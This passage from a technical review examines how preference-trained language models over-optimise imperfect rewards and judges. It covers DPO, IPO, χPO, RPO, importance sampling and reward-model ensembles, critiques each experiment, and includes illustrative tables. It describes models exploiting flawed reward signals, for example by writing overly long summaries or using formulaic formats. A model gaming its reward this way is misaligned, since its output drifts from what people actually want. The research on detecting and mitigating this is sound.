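The theorems don't cover the path that training takes, so several groups have measured how a model's quality changes as it trains. They train with the same loss at several values of β, save copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way, and have every checkpoint respond to the same held-out prompts. They then plot response quality against the KL divergence from the reference model. Over-optimisation appears as a hump, with quality rising at first and then falling as the model moves further from the reference.

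KL divergence is a more useful horizontal axis than training steps, because a run with a low β can move further in 100 steps than a run with a high β does in 1,000. Most plots use its square root, which behaves more like a distance. If a model moves from a 50/50 choice between two responses to 60/40, the KL divergence is 0.020. Moving twice as far, to 70/30, makes the KL divergence about four times as large (0.082) but only doubles its square root, from 0.14 to 0.29.

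### What stands in for true quality

These plots need tens of thousands of judgements, too many for human raters, so researchers use one of two substitutes.

The first is a gold reward model, usually a large one, which both labels the preference pairs and scores the trained model's responses. A falling score therefore means the trained model is getting worse by the same standard used to label its training data. But the gold model can miss things that people care about. As a trained network, it may also overrate unusual responses, so the score could stay flat while people would notice the responses getting worse.

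The other substitute is a judge such as GPT-4, combined with pairs that people have labelled. This keeps real human preferences in the training data, but the judge's ratings may differ from the annotators', and judges also have their own biases. If the annotators preferred long summaries and the judge rates short ones higher, the win rate can fall because the model has correctly learned the annotators' preference.

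### Three losses and three model sizes on one task

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues applied this design to offline losses in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 preference pairs from the TL;DR summarisation task. They trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs, each making one pass through the data. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the dataset's summaries.

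With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell. At low β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the epoch, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. With 128 pairs per update, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates. The learning rate warmed up over the first 150, so the decline began soon after warm-up ended. This timing is approximate because each run had only a few checkpoints and a win rate near 50% on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points.

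Models moved further from the reference model when β was lower or the model was smaller. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter models reached much higher KL divergences than the larger ones and over-optimised almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO they showed little or none.

IPO's advantage fits its design, since its loss penalises overshooting the target for ρ. SLiC's loss, max(0, 1 − βρ), is zero once ρ reaches 1/β, so it neither rewards nor penalises further increases. SLiC performed much like DPO, which suggests that removing the reward for further increases is not enough to match IPO.

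A developer could not have found the peak from the usual training statistics. With DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy (the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly) correlated much with the win rate. With IPO, accuracy correlated weakly with the win rate, but only because larger models did better on both, and the correlation disappeared among models of the same size. Adding a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter runs changed the curve but did not remove the peak, so excessive length was not the whole problem.

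Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also trained a small network on a toy problem to see where the probability goes. The problem has 27 possible responses, each a sequence of three choices. They fine-tuned the network on three of these responses and then trained it on a single preference pair. Under all three losses, a large share of the probability moved to responses outside the pair, and repeated DPO runs distributed it differently. This is easier to observe in a toy problem because nobody can list every response a language model could give, but one pair is extremely little data.

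### The fitted curve

The hump has a fitted formula, which Gao and colleagues first used for RLHF with a gold reward model:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here $d$ is the distance from the reference model and $R$ is quality, best read as the gain over the reference model because the formula gives 0 at $d=0$. The constant $a$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how strongly greater distance offsets that rise. Both are fitted to data. The original papers call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to the β in the DPO loss.

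The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, and its value there is $bd$. With the invented values $a=10$ and $b=5$, in percentage points of win rate, the gain peaks at 13.6 points when $d=2.7$ (a KL divergence of 7.4). It falls back to zero by $d=7.4$ (a KL divergence of 55).

On the TL;DR results, this formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports a curve that rises and then falls with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ without showing that the logarithmic form is right. The constants also depend on the model and the data, so a developer with a new task would have to measure a curve before fitting the formula and could not use it to decide in advance where to stop.

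There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that distance alone determines quality. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) disputes the belief that the best achievable gain in reward grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The exact gain follows from the earlier formula for the reward, $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z$. If we average it over the best policy's responses, then over the reference model's, and subtract, $Z$ cancels:

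$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]=\beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi^*)\big]$$

The gain depends on β and on the KL divergence in both directions, so two policies with the same KL divergence on the usual plot can have different rewards. This result applies to the exact optimum for a known reward. With an imperfect reward, the paper finds that the true gain departs further from the ideal as the reward's error grows and the KL penalty weakens. This agrees with the experiments but doesn't predict where a DPO run will peak.

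### What the TL;DR experiment left open

The main experiment used one task, one judge and one model family. An appendix adds a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. Over-optimisation was similar there with DPO and SLiC, which is good evidence that the problem isn't limited to summarisation. The appendix doesn't test IPO, so the evidence that IPO is more resistant comes only from TL;DR. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues lacked the computing power to train models above 6.9 billion parameters, and three sizes are too few to predict whether the problem disappears in much larger models.

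### Why a higher likelihood need not mean better responses

DPO tends to make the chosen responses less likely. Some decline is expected, even though it looks like a fault, because developers have often fine-tuned the reference model on those same responses. The responses therefore resemble the reference model's own output, and almost any movement away from that model makes them less likely on average. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted the win rate against this decline, they found another hump-shaped curve, in which the win rate rose as the chosen responses became somewhat less likely, then fell when the decline went too far.

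*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) studied this relationship directly. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback (62,600 pairs) and on a private dataset of over 100,000 pairs that included multilingual conversation, code and tool use. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss based on SLiC, with six settings for each. A closed-source reward model scored the trained models' responses to 433 prompts against those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models.

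The best models usually had a mid-range likelihood for chosen responses and a mid-range gap between chosen and rejected ones, rather than the highest value of either. This held for both model sizes and both datasets. On UltraFeedback, a quadratic curve relating likelihood to win probability had 24% less error than a straight line for the 7-billion-parameter model and 26% less for the larger one. A quadratic always fits at least as well as a line, and many of the points are checkpoints from the same run, so these figures are only moderate evidence that win probability peaks at a mid-range likelihood.

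A chosen response is only the better of two, and there may be hundreds of other good ways to answer the prompt. Raising its likelihood teaches the model to favour that wording over the others. Shi and colleagues found that models that gave chosen responses a lower likelihood wrote more varied responses, and they think this variety helps on new prompts, up to a point.

The best likelihood also depends on the test. On two sets of factual questions, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, models that gave the chosen responses a higher likelihood scored better. A question such as who wrote a certain song has one right answer, so varied responses help little. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) similarly argues that reasoning requires a model to make correct solutions likely, not merely rank them above wrong ones. In its DPO runs, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stopped growing late in training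 while that of the rejected ones fell sharply. Keeping the chosen responses likely could therefore help on mathematics but hurt on open-ended requests.

### Two warning signs

Since likelihood alone doesn't reveal when to stop, Shi and colleagues looked for other signals in the model's next-token probabilities. They took the ten most likely tokens at each step and calculated two quantities:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i\log_2 p_i,\qquad M=\sum_{i=1}^{10}q_i$$

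Here $q_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, $M$ is the total probability of the ten tokens, and $p_i=q_i/M$ is the probability of token $i$ rescaled so that the ten add up to one. The entropy $H$ measures how evenly the model spreads probability among the ten. It is 0 if one token has all of that probability and 3.3 if all ten are equally likely.

The invented example below uses four tokens instead of ten. The first column gives the probability of the token that appears in the chosen response.

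| Stage | Chosen token | Three other tokens | Entropy | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0.80 | 0.10, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Useful variety | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.15, 0.06 | 1.66 | 0.96 |
| Warning: entropy falls | 0.03 | 0.90, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.96 |
| Warning: total falls | 0.20 | 0.18, 0.17, 0.15 | 1.99 | 0.70 |

At first the chosen token loses its dominance, alternatives become more likely and entropy rises. If training continues, a different token can become dominant, and entropy falls again. Alternatively, the probability can spread so widely that the model often picks tokens outside the top group, which may lead to errors such as switching language mid-response.

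With DPO and IPO on UltraFeedback, entropy rose and then fell, often changing direction at about the same time as the win probability. On the private dataset, the 35-billion-parameter model's entropy and win probability both dropped after 500 steps in the worst DPO and IPO runs. Total probability fell only with the hinge loss on UltraFeedback, and Shi and colleagues did not see this fall on the private dataset at either model size.

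Falling entropy is therefore the better supported of the two signs. Both are easy to monitor because they need no judge. But a turn that coincides with the peak gives little advance notice, and a threshold from one task may not suit another, since a request for a random number between 0 and 10 should produce higher entropy than most factual questions. Both models came from one company, so the signs need testing on other model families.

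### Whether the hump recurs on newer models and checkable tasks

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the TL;DR experiment with a newer model, Llama 3.2 3B, training for two epochs with three seeds. At β = 0.01, most methods, including DPO with a supervised loss and DPO with a length penalty, peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. χPO and the paper's proposed importance-sampling method avoided the decline.

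Besides using a newer model, Nguyen and colleagues used a gold reward model both to label the pairs and to score the summaries, so disagreement between annotators and judge cannot explain the fall. Together with the GPT-4 results, this experiment makes over-optimisation on TL;DR at low β one of the more secure findings in this literature. It still provides little evidence about other kinds of task.

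Mathematics provides a cleaner test of quality, since a program can check the final answer. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models wrote eight solutions to each problem in the MATH training set. The models were then trained offline with a loss that makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely, without pairing them. After about 14,000 steps, accuracy on 500 held-out problems dropped clearly. No reward model or judge scored the answers, so the drop was not an artefact of either.

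But the cause in mathematics may differ from the cause in summarisation. A wrong solution often shares most of its steps with a correct one, so training that makes the wrong solution less likely also makes the shared steps less likely. Oh and colleagues found that the updates from good and bad responses opposed each other much more on MATH than on Anthropic's dialogues or film reviews. In the runs that collapsed, correct and wrong solutions both became steadily less likely. If this is the main cause, a fix that keeps summaries from drifting into unfamiliar styles might do little for mathematics.

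The shape of the curve is also harder to compare, because the plot uses training steps instead of KL divergence and the loss is not DPO. Oh and colleagues note that earlier work reported a similar collapse with DPO under extended training, so a late decline on mathematics is plausible for DPO too. However, none of these experiments plots DPO's accuracy against KL divergence on problems with checkable answers.

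### How a single β can reverse a comparison

Many papers train each method once, at one β, and compare the final checkpoints. Suppose a team does this with methods A and B and gets the following hypothetical curves.

| Training completed | A: KL | A: win rate | B: KL | B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 56% | 2 | 50% |
| 50% | 10 | 60% | 4 | 53% |
| 75% | 20 | 55% | 7 | 55% |
| 100% | 35 | 48% | 10 | 56% |

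A does better than B at both KL divergences where the two can be compared, by 56% to 53% at 4 and by 60% to 56% at 10. B wins at the final checkpoints, by 56% to 48%, because A moved faster and went past its peak. From those checkpoints alone, the team might report that B produces better models. A would have won if the team had stopped it halfway, or perhaps used a higher β.

Comparing the best checkpoints at this β would correct that mistake, but might underrate B. Its win rate is still rising at the end, so a lower β could take it past 60%. The team needs runs at several values of β, ideally with at least one on each side of each method's peak. A less demanding version plots only the final model from each run. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) does this for DPO and three variants on Anthropic's dialogues, with β at 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01.

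The team should also choose each method's checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its win rate on another. If four checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has an independent error of about 3 points, the highest of the four will overstate the true win rate by about 3 points on average, which is nearly as large as A's four-point lead.

B's result at the final checkpoint can still matter in practice, because a developer who cannot reliably score checkpoints may prefer a method that declines slowly to one with a higher peak. This advantage lies in tolerating poor settings, and readers need the full curves to distinguish it from an advantage in the best model each method can produce.

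## How proposed mitigations were tested by their authors

Researchers who propose a mitigation are usually the first to test it. They choose the task, baseline and settings, and these choices affect whether a good result means the method produces better models or only models that get worse more slowly.

### χPO on forum summaries

χPO's guarantee covers any task that meets its assumptions, but Huang and colleagues tested the method on only one, and they call the evaluation preliminary. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion parameters on about 93,000 TL;DR pairs, with DPO as the only baseline. Each method ran with three seeds at two values of β and three lengths of training. GPT-4o then compared the final models' summaries of 512 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. The table gives the win rates and their standard errors over seeds.

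| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

Huang and colleagues consider β = 0.05 with one epoch a standard setting for DPO. In that setting, χPO leads DPO by 0.7 points, but the difference has a standard error of about 2.5, so the two methods are effectively tied. After four epochs at the same β, χPO leads by 10 points. At β = 0.005, DPO's models are poor after one epoch and lose almost every comparison after four, while χPO's models still win about half.

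The two methods' best results are therefore nearly the same (56.5% and 55.8%), but their worst are far apart (48.0% and 0.5%). On this evidence, a developer who can try several DPO settings and score the results has little reason to expect a better model from χPO. A developer who has to guess β and the training length could use χPO to avoid a very poor model.

DPO's peak may be higher than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues also scored checkpoints every 250 steps over two epochs, and DPO peaked at around half an epoch, with a lot of variation between seeds, then declined. The table includes only final models from runs of at least one epoch, so it leaves out DPO stopped near its peak.

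χPO is not immune to long training either. At β = 0.05 its win rate fell by 8 points between two epochs and four. Huang and colleagues also describe it as robust over two orders of magnitude of β, but the two values in the table differ only by a factor of ten.

The choice of model probably made the contrast larger, since Pythia models of this size over-optimised sooner than larger ones in the earlier TL;DR experiments. With a larger model, χPO might have less damage to prevent.

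### The loss that these runs used

Most of the χPO runs did not use the loss from the theorem. That loss contains the ratio z between a response's current probability and its original one, and large values of z sometimes made training unstable. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced z + log z with a more general function, and clipped its first term to avoid numerical errors:

$$\tilde\phi(z)=z^{\alpha}+\gamma\log z$$

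Setting α and γ to 1 gives the original loss. Setting α to 1/4 weakens the penalty, so for a response that has become 10,000 times as likely, the first term is 10 instead of 10,000. Huang and colleagues ran a small grid search with α at 1/4 or 1 and γ at 0.1 or 1. Their list of final settings gives α as 1.25 or 2, which seems to mean 1 + α. If so, only the runs at β = 0.05 with two epochs used the original loss, and all the others used α = 1/4. Huang and colleagues expect a similar guarantee for α = 1/4, with a slower rate, but did not write out the proof.

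The search also tried four configurations of χPO at each β, while the settings list shows only one for DPO. If four configurations are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1.3 points, the highest of the four will overstate the true win rate by about 1.3 points on average. If Huang and colleagues chose α and γ using the win rates they reported, this effect alone could explain χPO's 0.7-point lead at the standard setting, but not the large gaps elsewhere in the table.

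A harder problem is that β has a different effect in each loss. If one response's reward is 1 unit higher than another's, and the other's probability hasn't changed, DPO at β = 0.005 fits the gap by multiplying the better response's probability by $e^{200}$. The χPO version used at that β (α = 1/4, γ = 0.1) multiplies it by about 1.6 billion, as DPO would at a β of about 0.047. This matching β varies with the reward gap, from about 0.03 for a gap of 0.5 to about 0.08 for a gap of 2.

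By this rough measure, χPO at β = 0.005 should be compared with DPO at β = 0.05:

| Epochs | χPO, β = 0.005 | DPO, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.6% | 55.8% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 50.3% |
| 4 | 51.6% | 38.0% |

DPO is now ahead after one epoch, but χPO is well ahead after four. So χPO's tolerance of long training doesn't seem to depend on how β is scaled, but much of its apparent tolerance of a low β does. The KL measurements are consistent with this, since χPO's models stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO's did at the same β.

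Both methods also used the same learning rate. This may make the comparison unfair, because the two losses may have different best rates and Huang and colleagues report no separate search for either.

### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

Liu and colleagues tested RPO, which adds a supervised loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss, with larger models and more varied prompts. They followed the DPO recipes for two open chat models, both named Zephyr. One recipe starts from a fine-tuned Mistral 7B and uses UltraFeedback. The other starts from a fine-tuned Gemma 7B and uses Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K, a small mixture of public preference datasets. They compared RPO with the released Zephyr models and with DPO models they trained themselves. They list a single random seed.

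The AlpacaEval 2 figures below are win rates adjusted for length.

| Model | Mistral: MT-Bench | Mistral: AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma: MT-Bench | Gemma: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 5.09 | 7.2% | 7.27 | 8.4% |
| Released Zephyr (DPO) | 7.20 | 13.2% | 7.72 | 14.8% |
| Liu and colleagues' DPO | 7.28 | 21.2% | 7.69 | 15.4% |
| RPO | 7.38 | 23.3% | 7.92 | 15.5% |

RPO has the highest score in every column, but its margin over DPO is small. With Mistral, Liu and colleagues' own DPO model beat the released DPO model by 8 points on AlpacaEval 2, nearly four times RPO's lead over their DPO model. If they had compared RPO only with the released model, it would have led by 10 points, and most of that lead would not have come from the supervised loss.

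They also compared RPO with DPO on held-out prompts from the training datasets. GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses 56% of the time with Mistral and 54% with Gemma. They did not use these prompts to choose the weight of the supervised loss. They discarded a quarter of the 200 prompts because GPT-4's judgements were unusable. With 150 left, each figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so neither is clearly different from 50%.

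As evidence that RPO reduces over-optimisation, Liu and colleagues show that chosen responses stayed more likely during RPO training than during DPO training. This result is close to guaranteed, since the supervised loss directly rewards making those responses likely. It also doesn't show that quality stopped falling, because Shi and colleagues found that the best models often give chosen responses only a mid-range likelihood. Testing the claim would require plotting the quality of RPO's responses as training continues.

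Further tests covered mathematics, reasoning and coding with the Gemma model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, RPO scored 49.9% and DPO scored 45.3%, almost exactly the score before preference training. RPO led by 3.4 points on the easier questions of ARC, a science quiz, and trailed by 0.2 on the harder ones. The two tied on the standard version of MBPP, a set of short programming problems. These runs used a different loss, which averages the supervised term over the response's tokens, and a β of 0.5 instead of 0.05. They therefore provide little evidence about the version of RPO that Liu and colleagues tested on chat. The models were also tested on new questions without being retrained for each kind of task.

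Liu and colleagues prove that RPO's guarantee extends to a different set of prompts, but weakened by a factor equal to the largest ratio between a prompt's probability in the new set and its probability in training. If coding questions make up 1% of the training prompts and 50% of the new ones, this factor is at least 50. If the new set includes a kind of prompt that never occurs in training, the factor is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

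They checked this condition for MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 by converting every prompt into a list of 1,536 numbers and plotting the prompts along the two directions in which the training prompts varied most. They judged that the training prompts covered the test prompts well enough. This is weak support for the condition, because the training and test prompts could easily differ in the 1,534 dimensions that were not plotted.

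### Importance sampling

Nguyen and colleagues try to make the penalty in an offline loss apply to the model's own current responses, as it does in RLHF. They use importance sampling, a standard statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by a weight:

$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

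The loss gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to produce and less to those it would rarely produce. If the reference model wrote the pairs and gives some probability to everything the current model might write, the weighted loss equals the online DPO loss on average. A few pairs could have very large weights, so Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight w. In three-seed tests of different caps, a moderate one worked best.

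For the summarisation pair in the earlier examples, one training run raised the chosen summary's log-probability by 1 and lowered the rejected one's by 3, so the importance weight w is $e^{-2}$, or 0.14. The other run lowered them by 2 and 6, so w is $e^{-8}$, or 0.0003. DPO gives the pair the same gradient weight, 0.401, in both runs. If we treat w as a constant, importance sampling reduces this to 0.054 in the first run and 0.0001 in the second.

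A pair therefore nearly stops influencing training once the model makes both of its responses unlikely. Nguyen and colleagues found that the average ratio fell during training, so the updates came from fewer and fewer pairs. At β = 0.01 on TL;DR, the model settled at a KL divergence of about 30. They liken this to early stopping that needs no validation set.

This helps explain why the method is stable, but online training would provide more. If a model has drifted into writing 150-word summaries and the dataset contains only short ones, reweighting the short ones cannot show whether the long ones are good, and the updates become very small. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased in such cases and call the bias "a blessing in disguise", because the model at least stops extrapolating.

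They also checked the mechanism in a toy problem with four possible responses by comparing the direction in which each penalty pushes the model. At high β, the ordinary offline penalty pushed in nearly the same direction as the true KL penalty. At low β, the two directions diverged and could even become opposed, while the weighted penalty's direction stayed close to that of the KL penalty throughout. The reference model in this problem gives every response a probability of at least 10%, so coverage is far better than it would be for a language model.

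The main test was the TL;DR experiment with Llama 3.2 3B described earlier, in which importance sampling and χPO avoided the late decline at β = 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues also trained with β at 0.05 and 0.1, and importance sampling had the highest average win rate across the three values. At β = 0.1 it moved further from the reference model than its competitors and still scored better, so staying close to that model can't fully explain its advantage there. This is better evidence of higher peak performance than χPO's own test provides, although the three values of β may not include a competitor's best setting.

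### Four mitigations against DPO on other data

Nguyen and colleagues also compared importance sampling with RPO, χPO and a version of DPO that penalises length, on two other training sets. They used a single setting, with β = 0.05 and one epoch of training. The first two columns show win rates on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues against the chosen responses in the dataset. The last two are for models trained on UltraFeedback. The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds.

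| Method | Dialogues, reward model | Dialogues, GPT judge | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 81.8 ± 0.5% | 71.1 ± 0.6% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
| RPO | 81.5 ± 0.4% | 66.5 ± 0.4% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 83.9 ± 0.8% | 58.0 ± 1.0% | 3.7% | 5.24 |
| χPO | 81.3 ± 1.5% | 67.2 ± 1.4% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| Importance sampling | 84.6 ± 0.6% | 74.0 ± 0.9% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

RPO did worse than DPO in every column, though sometimes only slightly (on AlpacaEval 2, the difference shows only before rounding). The small advantage that Liu and colleagues found with 7-billion-parameter models therefore did not recur with this smaller model. The base model, β and the weight of the supervised loss are among the possible reasons, but the experiment cannot separate them.

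χPO came first on AlpacaEval 2 and last on MT-Bench, even though both columns describe models trained on UltraFeedback. The AlpacaEval differences are small enough to be noise: a win rate near 6% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 0.8 points, and Nguyen and colleagues report no spread over seeds for that test or for MT-Bench. On the dialogues, the GPT judge put χPO about 4 points below DPO, which is harder to dismiss.

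None of this contradicts the finding that χPO tolerates poor settings. Nguyen and colleagues ran this comparison at the setting that Huang and colleagues call standard, where χPO had shown no clear advantage on TL;DR either. The TL;DR result at β = 0.01 is more relevant and supports χPO. A competing team obtained it with a different model and scoring method, so the evidence that χPO resists over-optimisation on TL;DR no longer depends on a single experiment. There is not yet comparable evidence for other tasks.

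Importance sampling leads DPO by about 3 points on the dialogues under both scoring methods. The spread across seeds is small, but it covers only differences between training runs. The GPT judge scored responses to 256 prompts, so the choice of prompts adds an error of nearly 3 points to each win rate, though some of this cancels in the comparison if all methods answered the same prompts. It is also unclear whether the judge was GPT-4, as stated in the main text, or the much smaller GPT-4o mini, as stated in the appendix.

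The length penalty's rank depended heavily on the scorer. It came second according to the reward model but last according to the GPT judge, 13 points below DPO. A paper that reported only the reward model's scores could have presented the penalty as an improvement.

Nguyen and colleagues used the same batch size and learning rate for every method. They tested several caps for importance sampling, their own method, but list no similar search over the weight of RPO's supervised loss or χPO's α and γ. Some of importance sampling's lead could therefore come from more tuning.

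### Reward-model ensembles on three tasks

The mitigation tested on the widest range of tasks, the reward model ensemble, comes from online training. Several reward models score each response and a rule combines their scores, in the hope that one model's mistake will stand out against the others. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles in *Helping or Herding?* on TL;DR, on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, and on a task that rewards summaries of XSum articles for being consistent with their source.

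They first measured how much reward models disagree. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed. They fine-tuned each one five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. These models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the largest size, for instance, accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

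The reward models agreed less on new responses. Given 16 responses to the same prompt, two models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, on both TL;DR and the helpfulness dialogues and at every model size. Disagreement also grew during reinforcement learning, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Held-out accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem in any of the 25 models.

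Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models at a time, using the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation. They also tried the minimum, which did worse. Two invented sets of scores show when combining reward models can help.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic, one model fooled | 2.0, −0.4, −0.5, −0.5, −0.6 | 0.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
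| Long-winded, all models fooled | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The more cautious rules reject the off-topic response, but no rule can detect an error that every model shares, so diversity among the models matters. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models.

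The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward, so two equally good reward models can have different zero points, which would make the median of their scores meaningless. To make the scores comparable, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty during training that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero.

The test used separate models trained at several strengths of KL penalty, each for long enough to roughly converge, so that whole curves could be compared instead of single settings. It also used a second method, best-of-n, which draws several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger reward model scored the results. Its errors might resemble those of the smaller reward models, so a separate judge based on PaLM 2 scored them too.

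In tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, and the remaining failures depended on the task. Models trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality on TL;DR wrote summaries that were too long, and models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. If the researchers had tested only factual consistency, they might have concluded that ensembles needed an added reward for length, which could have made the TL;DR summaries worse.

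Reward-model ensembles don't carry over directly to offline preference optimisation, because DPO has no separate reward model to put in an ensemble. PEPO, by Barla and colleagues, applies a similar idea by training several DPO-like models and relying on the lowest probability any of them gives. But evidence for ensembles in online training doesn't count as evidence for PEPO, because PEPO combines its models differently and cannot draw on new responses during training.

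### Which mitigations have met each other

Huang and colleagues compared χPO only with DPO, and Liu and colleagues compared RPO only with models trained by DPO. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles with single reward models and other ensembles, so their results don't show whether an ensemble would beat an offline mitigation. Only Nguyen and colleagues ran several offline mitigations side by side, and they had proposed one of them, which could bias the comparison. Larger comparisons, including one of 20 DPO variants under one set-up, can reduce that risk if they tune every loss equally.

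The table lists the narrowest claim that each test supports well.

| Mitigation | Training tasks | Models | Baselines | Seeds | Supported claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | TL;DR | Pythia 1B | DPO | 3 | Loses much less quality than DPO in long training on TL;DR |
| RPO (DPO with a supervised loss) | UltraFeedback; Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K | Mistral 7B; Gemma 7B | DPO | 1 listed | Keeps chosen responses more likely; any gain in quality over DPO is small |
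| Importance sampling | TL;DR; Anthropic dialogues; UltraFeedback | Llama 3.2 3B | DPO, RPO, χPO, DPO with a length penalty | 3; no spread given for UltraFeedback | Avoids the late decline on TL;DR at low β; modest lead over DPO on the dialogues at one setting |
| Reward-model ensembles (online training and best-of-n) | TL;DR; helpfulness dialogues; factual consistency on XSum | T5-large; PaLM 2 XXS | Single reward models | 25 reward models per task and size | Reduce over-optimisation on three tasks, with different failures remaining on each |

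## Comparisons of many losses under one set-up

To compare many losses under one set-up, researchers train a model with each loss, using the same starting model, preference pairs, code and tests. Any difference in the results then comes from the losses, their settings or chance. Fair settings are difficult to choose because β has a different scale in each loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for good settings for each loss separately. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) gave each loss a single group of settings and used the computing power saved to cover more losses, seeds and model sizes.

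Neither study tested χPO, RPO or importance sampling, so although they provide evidence about which loss produces the best model, they provide very little about which one resists over-optimisation.

### A supervised stage and a tuned β for every loss

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO and SimPO. Two of the others, ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning), normally skip the separate supervised stage. They train the base model directly on a supervised loss plus a preference loss, with no reference model and no β. ORPO's loss is

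$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p_w-\lambda\log\sigma(o_w-o_l),\qquad o=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities of a response's tokens, and λ sets the weight of the preference loss.

To compare all eight losses on equal terms, Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the supervised loss into a separate, earlier stage and multiplied $o$ by a new parameter β. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on UltraFeedback, moving the supervised loss raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Adding a supervised stage was not enough by itself, since a model that had that stage but also kept the supervised term in its ORPO loss scored only 13.4%.

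A study could therefore report that ORPO loses to DPO by 9 points or that the two are about equal, depending on which version of ORPO it used. The one-stage version might also have done better with a larger weight on the preference loss (λ), because its best λ was 1, the largest value in the search.

Tuning β then added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on AlpacaEval 2. On TL;DR, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points.

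For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with several learning rates. All their experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total. The table gives each loss's best result, in per cent. The TL;DR column gives the win rate against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4o, and the UltraFeedback columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The maths columns give average accuracy on six test sets after training on 52,864 preference pairs of mathematical solutions.

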